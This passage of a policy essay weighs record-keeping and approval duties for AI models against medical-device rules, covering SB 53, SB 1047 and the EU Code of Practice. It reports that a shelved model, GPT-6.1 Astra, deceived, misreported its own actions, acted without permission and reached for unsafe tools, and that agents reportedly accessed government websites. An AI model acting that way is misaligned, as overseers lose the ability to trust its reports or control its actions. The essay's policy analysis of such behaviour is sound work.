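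Approval gives a regulator power that record-keeping duties alone do not. AI Now Institute points out that the FDA can keep a drug company from marketing its product, while large technology firms can treat fines as a budgeted expense. A company that only has to keep its test results can record a terrible one and release the model anyway. But an agency needs a standard for approval. For a pump, the standard is that it is safe and does its job. AI Now Institute notes that there is no consensus on what effectiveness means for AI. This is another form of the problem that general-purpose AI has no defined intended use.

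A regulator could today withhold approval until a developer had run its planned tests and submitted the results. It would find it much harder to decide whether a general-purpose model's benefits outweigh its risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high compliance costs could leave the market to the largest companies, and suggests lighter duties for small firms with few users. Most of that cost would come from the approval process and the tests it required, since keeping the results costs little.

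Together, the objections support dividing the work between the model's developer and the companies that build on it. A company that turns a model into a symptom checker should validate the symptom checker. The developer should test for harms that don't depend on a particular application, and should document the version, the tests and the results. Its customers need those records too. Without them, the symptom-checker company would not know what the developer had tested or when the model had changed, and would have to begin its evaluation from scratch. AI Now Institute calls clear documentation of the underlying model a minimum condition for evaluating anything built on it.

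### The product that never goes on sale

Most of these duties assume that a product eventually reaches the public, but a company that abandons a device after a study on patients must still keep the study's records for at least two years in the United States and ten in the European Union. Under the US regulation on eCFR, a sponsor, including one that closes or loses interest, may hand the records to anyone who accepts legal responsibility for them, if it notifies FDA within ten working days.

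OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September 2026, is a test case for the AI rules. The company had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, says the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, including on "model laziness", and described a trade-off between staying within instructions and persisting when a task gets difficult.

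OpenAI tested a new version of its model against the previous one and decided not to ship it, much as the pump's maker would have had to. The test results would interest anyone who studies deceptive models, but OpenAI may not have to keep them.

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill from shortly before it passed. If GPT-6.1 Astra stayed inside the company, OpenAI owed the public no report on it. The duty to retain redacted text would not cover the test results either.

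The California law published at Public.Law requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of using its frontier models internally, and to explain how the company reviews its assessments before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. The developer must follow its framework. The law does not require the framework to promise that test results for unreleased models will be preserved, but if OpenAI's framework did promise this, destroying them would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

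OpenAI must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra probably do not count as such an assessment. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A finding that a model sometimes misstates its actions bears on that risk, but a company could reasonably classify it as an ordinary quality problem. Any summary would be confidential. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure duties to meet opponents' concerns.

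The deception itself would not necessarily be a reportable incident either. Under the definition, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. So the state may have received a confidential summary at most, and the public knows about as much as Jain told a newspaper. SB 53's main section doesn't require OpenAI to keep the test results, though the lawsuit over the company's other incidents may require it to keep some of those results.

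Earlier versions of SB 1047 would have applied sooner. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the March 2024 draft, which required a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities beforehand to test a model as soon as training finished. By June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a developer had to assess a model before using or releasing it. Under the final bill, OpenAI would have needed a record for GPT-6.1 Astra only if its staff had also used the model for ordinary work, and the retention period still depended on the model being available. Each revision moved the duty closer to release, and SB 53 then tied its public reporting to release itself.

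The two-year rule in device law covers studies on people. Records of bench tests of software go into the design file, which has a minimum retention period that runs from the device's release. If a maker abandons a pump before any patient has used it, that period may never start. OpenAI's tests were more like bench tests than a clinical trial, so a strict analogy would give little reason to make the company keep the records.

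A device study creates record duties because the device has already reached people it could hurt. An AI agent with internet access can also reach people, whether or not it has been released. According to Mint, the Australian government and the United Nations both found that OpenAI's agents had gained access to their websites. A model used outside a sealed test environment is closer to a device in a trial than to one on a bench, so record duties could reasonably begin with the first such use.

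Developers can fairly object that they train many experimental models and abandon most of them, though the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exclude the small ones. A more serious problem is that a duty to keep test results, without a duty to test, gives a company that fears bad results a reason to test less. The March 2024 draft avoided this by requiring the tests as well.

If companies keep only the records of models they released, later researchers will see mostly models that passed. If a developer tests ten models for deception, shelves three and discards their results, nobody can compare those three with the other seven to check whether the test actually measured deception. Nor can anyone check whether the next model has the same fault as a shelved one.

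The retention period also needs a different starting point. The European Code of Practice counts its ten years from the date a model goes on the market, which may never happen for GPT-6.1 Astra. Counting from the day the developer deletes the parameters would be safer than counting from the day the company abandoned the model, because staff can restart an abandoned model, or a thief can copy it, as long as the file exists. The abandonment date would, however, be simple to prove.
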